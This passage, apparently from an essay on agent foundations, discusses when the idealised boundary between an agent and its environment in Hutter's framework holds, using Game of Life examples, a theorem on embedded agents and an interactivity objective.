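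In the Game of Life, the next state of a 10 × 10 patch depends on the patch and the 44 cells around it. Its state two steps ahead depends on 96 surrounding cells, and the number grows with each further step. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some number of steps, the only outside cells that affect the agent's internal state are its input cells, then the agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory that interacts with a POMDP. Whether the usual boundary between agent and environment exists therefore depends on this part of the world. If a glider can hit the internal cells from the side, the condition fails and there is no such boundary.

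The POMDP has infinitely many states and the agent has finitely many, so the world is bigger than the agent, however large the agent is. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that the agent maximise *interactivity* instead of reward. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained higher interactivity as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it.

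The need to keep learning comes partly from this choice of goal. In the earlier world where the reward is always the maximum, even a tiny embedded agent that never learns is optimal for reward. The theorem about the boundary doesn't depend on interactivity, and it gives a more useful test of when Hutter's model applies.

### When the separation does no harm

Defenders of the idealised boundary value it because it makes agents easier to analyse, and don't claim that it is realistic. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues that "future AI" is too informal an idea to prove anything about, so a designer needs a well-defined algorithm to analyse, even if nobody could run it. Wyeth and Hutter think Hutter was justified in treating actions as inputs because they find it so hard to establish anything about joint AIXI.

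This defence works well for questions about information, such as what an agent can learn from a given stream of percepts, or whether hiding the reward matters. It works best for impossibility results. The proof that no policy can do well in both of the worlds that punish opposite first moves covers every possible way of choosing actions. A physical agent that interacts with those worlds only through actions and percepts also follows some policy, so the result applies to it regardless of its speed, size or physical makeup.

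Positive results don't transfer as easily, because a physical agent may be unable to carry out the policy recommended in a theorem. Separating the agent from its world is still a reasonable approximation for a chess program on a well-protected computer, where the designer can write the thinking time into the rules. It is a poor approximation when an agent must decide how much to think, whether to protect or rewrite its own program, or how to deal with someone who can read that program, because each answer depends on something the model leaves out.
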